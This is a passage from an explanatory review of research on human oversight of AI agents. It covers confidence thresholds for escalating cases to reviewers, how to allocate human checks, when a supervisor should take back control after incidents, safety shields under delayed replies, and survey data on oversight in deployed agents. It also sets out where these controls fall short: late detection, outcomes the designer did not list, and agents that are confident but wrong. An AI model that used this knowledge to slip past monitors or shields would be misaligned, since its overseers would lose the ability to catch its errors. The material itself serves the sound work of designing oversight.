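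*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure for approving an agent for use. The agent completes each case and states its confidence. Cases with confidence above a threshold go through automatically, and the rest go to a person. The designer picks the cheapest threshold that meets a reliability target on one set of cases, then tests the same threshold on new cases. The system passes only if a cautious statistical estimate of its reliability, not just the average result, meets the target. Because the designer sets the threshold from actual results, the agent's confidence only has to be lower, on the whole, for cases it gets wrong, and doesn't have to be accurate.

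Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much of a reviewer's time an agent will need. The study replayed saved results and assumed how often reviewers would get escalated cases right, so a hospital would have to measure its own reviewers' accuracy before relying on these percentages.

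Review can also serve to measure how often an agent is right, which every calculation here takes as given. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide a budget of human judgements among many tasks when the aim is to estimate an average for each. Let w be the importance of a task, A the variation in people's judgements that the AI's predictions leave unexplained, and c the cost of one judgement. The best number of judgements for the task is proportional to

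√(wA/c)

At that point, one more unit of spending would reduce the weighted error equally on every task.

For example, suppose a designer audits two kinds of deletion, one that goes wrong 10% of the time and one that goes wrong 1% of the time. If both matter equally, the first should get about three times as many checks because its results vary more. If a mistake of the second kind does ten times as much harm and the designer wants to estimate average harm, the second should get about 3.3 times as many checks as the first.

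Designers rarely know A beforehand, so the method estimates it as the judgements come in. It assigns each new judgement to the task where it could plausibly help most for its cost, allowing for the chance that a task with few judgements is harder than it looks. In a synthetic test with 2,000 judgements, its error measure was 3.4% above the best possible, compared with 36.4% for an equal split. It matched the equal split's accuracy with up to 22.7% fewer judgements. On a real survey with 68 questions, the saving was at most 4.5%. The method helps most when tasks differ greatly in importance, cost and difficulty. It improves estimates of how reliable an agent is, but it doesn't select which individual actions somebody should stop.

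### When to take back control

An agent's reliability can also change during a task, because one mistake may lead to others. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. A supervisor either takes charge of a project or lets the AI work alone. She chooses how carefully to check while she is in charge and how urgently to switch modes. Checking weakens the effect of past incidents on future ones, but human work costs more than the AI's and every handover has a fee.

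In the deletion example, the agent should consider recent bad deletions when deciding whether to ask for approval. Suppose 1% of deletions are normally bad, but a bad one raises the chance that the next is bad to 10%. The value of a perfect, instant answer then rises from 0.05 to 0.5. If the fee for asking is 0.1, the agent normally shouldn't ask, but it should start asking after a bad deletion. If the extra risk halves every hour, it should keep asking for about 3.2 hours.

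Yan and colleagues' model is too complex for a simple threshold, so they trained a program to make the decisions from a record of past incidents in which older ones count for less. In the run they illustrate, the program became quicker to take control after incidents and to hand it back after a quiet period. In simulations that began with the AI in charge, the program scored −93.6 on a combined measure of project quality, costs and risk (higher is better), while leaving the AI in charge throughout scored −98.1. When a human started in charge, the program scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for permanent human control. A version without the record of incidents scored −97.2 from a human start, worse than permanent human control.

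People were in charge 0.9% of the time when incidents were half as contagious as in the main simulation, and 74% of the time when incidents were one and a half times as contagious. Higher handover fees made the program stay longer in whichever mode it started.

Yan and colleagues also checked whether real incidents cluster. In two collections of agent records, models that took earlier incidents into account predicted later ones better than models that did not. One test covered only 52 incidents in 78 coding sessions, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. Their simulations assume that checking works and that the supervisor learns of each incident promptly. If she finds out late, more incidents can occur before she takes over, a case the researchers leave to future work.

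### Staying safe until the answer arrives

Another approach is to let the agent continue, but only with actions that will still be safe when the information arrives. A program called a shield enforces this by checking each proposed action and blocking or replacing any that could lead to a forbidden outcome. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) extends the method to systems that receive information late, such as a car whose sensor data takes time to process.

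Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, sets out the reasoning as a game between the agent and its surroundings:

1. The designer lists the unsafe states and describes how every action, and every possible event, can change the situation.
2. The shield works out from which states the agent can avoid the unsafe ones forever, whatever its surroundings do.
3. With a delay, the agent knows only an earlier state and what it has done since, so several present states may be possible. The shield allows an action only if it keeps the agent safe in all of them.

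The shield guarantees that the system never enters an unsafe state, as long as the description is correct and the delay never exceeds the assumed maximum. This guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs or motives. When several replacement actions are safe, the shield can select the one that leads to the state with the highest "controllability", the longest delay under which that state would still be safe. Cano Córdoba tested shields in a grid world and a driving simulator.

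A human answer can be treated as information that arrives late. Suppose the deletion agent can move a folder to a recycle bin that empties after 48 hours. If the owner always replies within 24 hours, a shield that forbids permanent loss can allow the move, because she can still restore the folder. If her reply may take three days, the shield must block the move or require a bin that keeps files longer. A shield lets the agent use the time τ while keeping K small, but it also blocks actions that would probably have been harmless.

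Unlike a sensor, a person may never reply, so the delay has no maximum unless a timeout rule sets one. If the agent automatically restores the folder after 24 hours of silence, the shield can treat 24 hours as the longest possible wait. The shield still protects only against the outcomes the designer listed. If missed deadlines aren't on the list, the guarantee holds even when a colleague misses one because the folder is in the bin. The 2023 paper also leaves probabilistic environments and continuous time to future work.

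### Review in deployed systems

Organizations that use agents have mostly relied on simpler limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people working on 86 agents in regular or pilot use. Of the 60 people who answered a question about how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said ten or fewer, and 47% said fewer than five. Teams said in interviews that they had deliberately limited their agents' independence to keep them reliable. Some agents could only read data or suggest actions, and engineers carried out the suggestions themselves.

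Delay seems to matter little in many of these settings. Two thirds of the agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 teams had tasks that could run in the background, some in hourly or overnight batches. These figures describe how long users would wait for the agent, not how long the agent would wait for a person, but they suggest that the discount rate r is often low. Two teams used another language model to score the agent's answers, then sent experts the low-scoring ones and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample protects against an agent that is confident but wrong, because experts see answers they would otherwise not review.

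The survey closed in October 2025 and drew heavily on the researchers' own contacts, so current practice may be less restrictive. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a more recent case study of software work at a financial technology company, reports an average of 2.9 human interventions (median 2) and 7.8 rounds of work per request. The product that averaged 9.4 rounds had slightly fewer interventions than the one that averaged 6.7, so limiting an agent's steps isn't the same as limiting how much help it needs.

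It is harder to know whether review comes at the right moment. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and judged which safeguards could have reached the original mistake. Human review could have reached it in 33% of runs, and a rule for stopping stalled work in 40%. An independent AI judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have reached it in 74%. In 72% of runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, but the agents rarely acted on it.

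A language model made these judgements, nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place, and the recorded runs had no human overseers. Still, the timing of the mistakes is useful to a designer who can ask for only a few reviews. In the runs where Wang and colleagues could measure this, the typical mistake came 18% of the way through. In 37 of the 95 runs, the mistake arose while the agents were setting up or planning the task, so a person asked to approve the plan might have seen it before any work depended on it.
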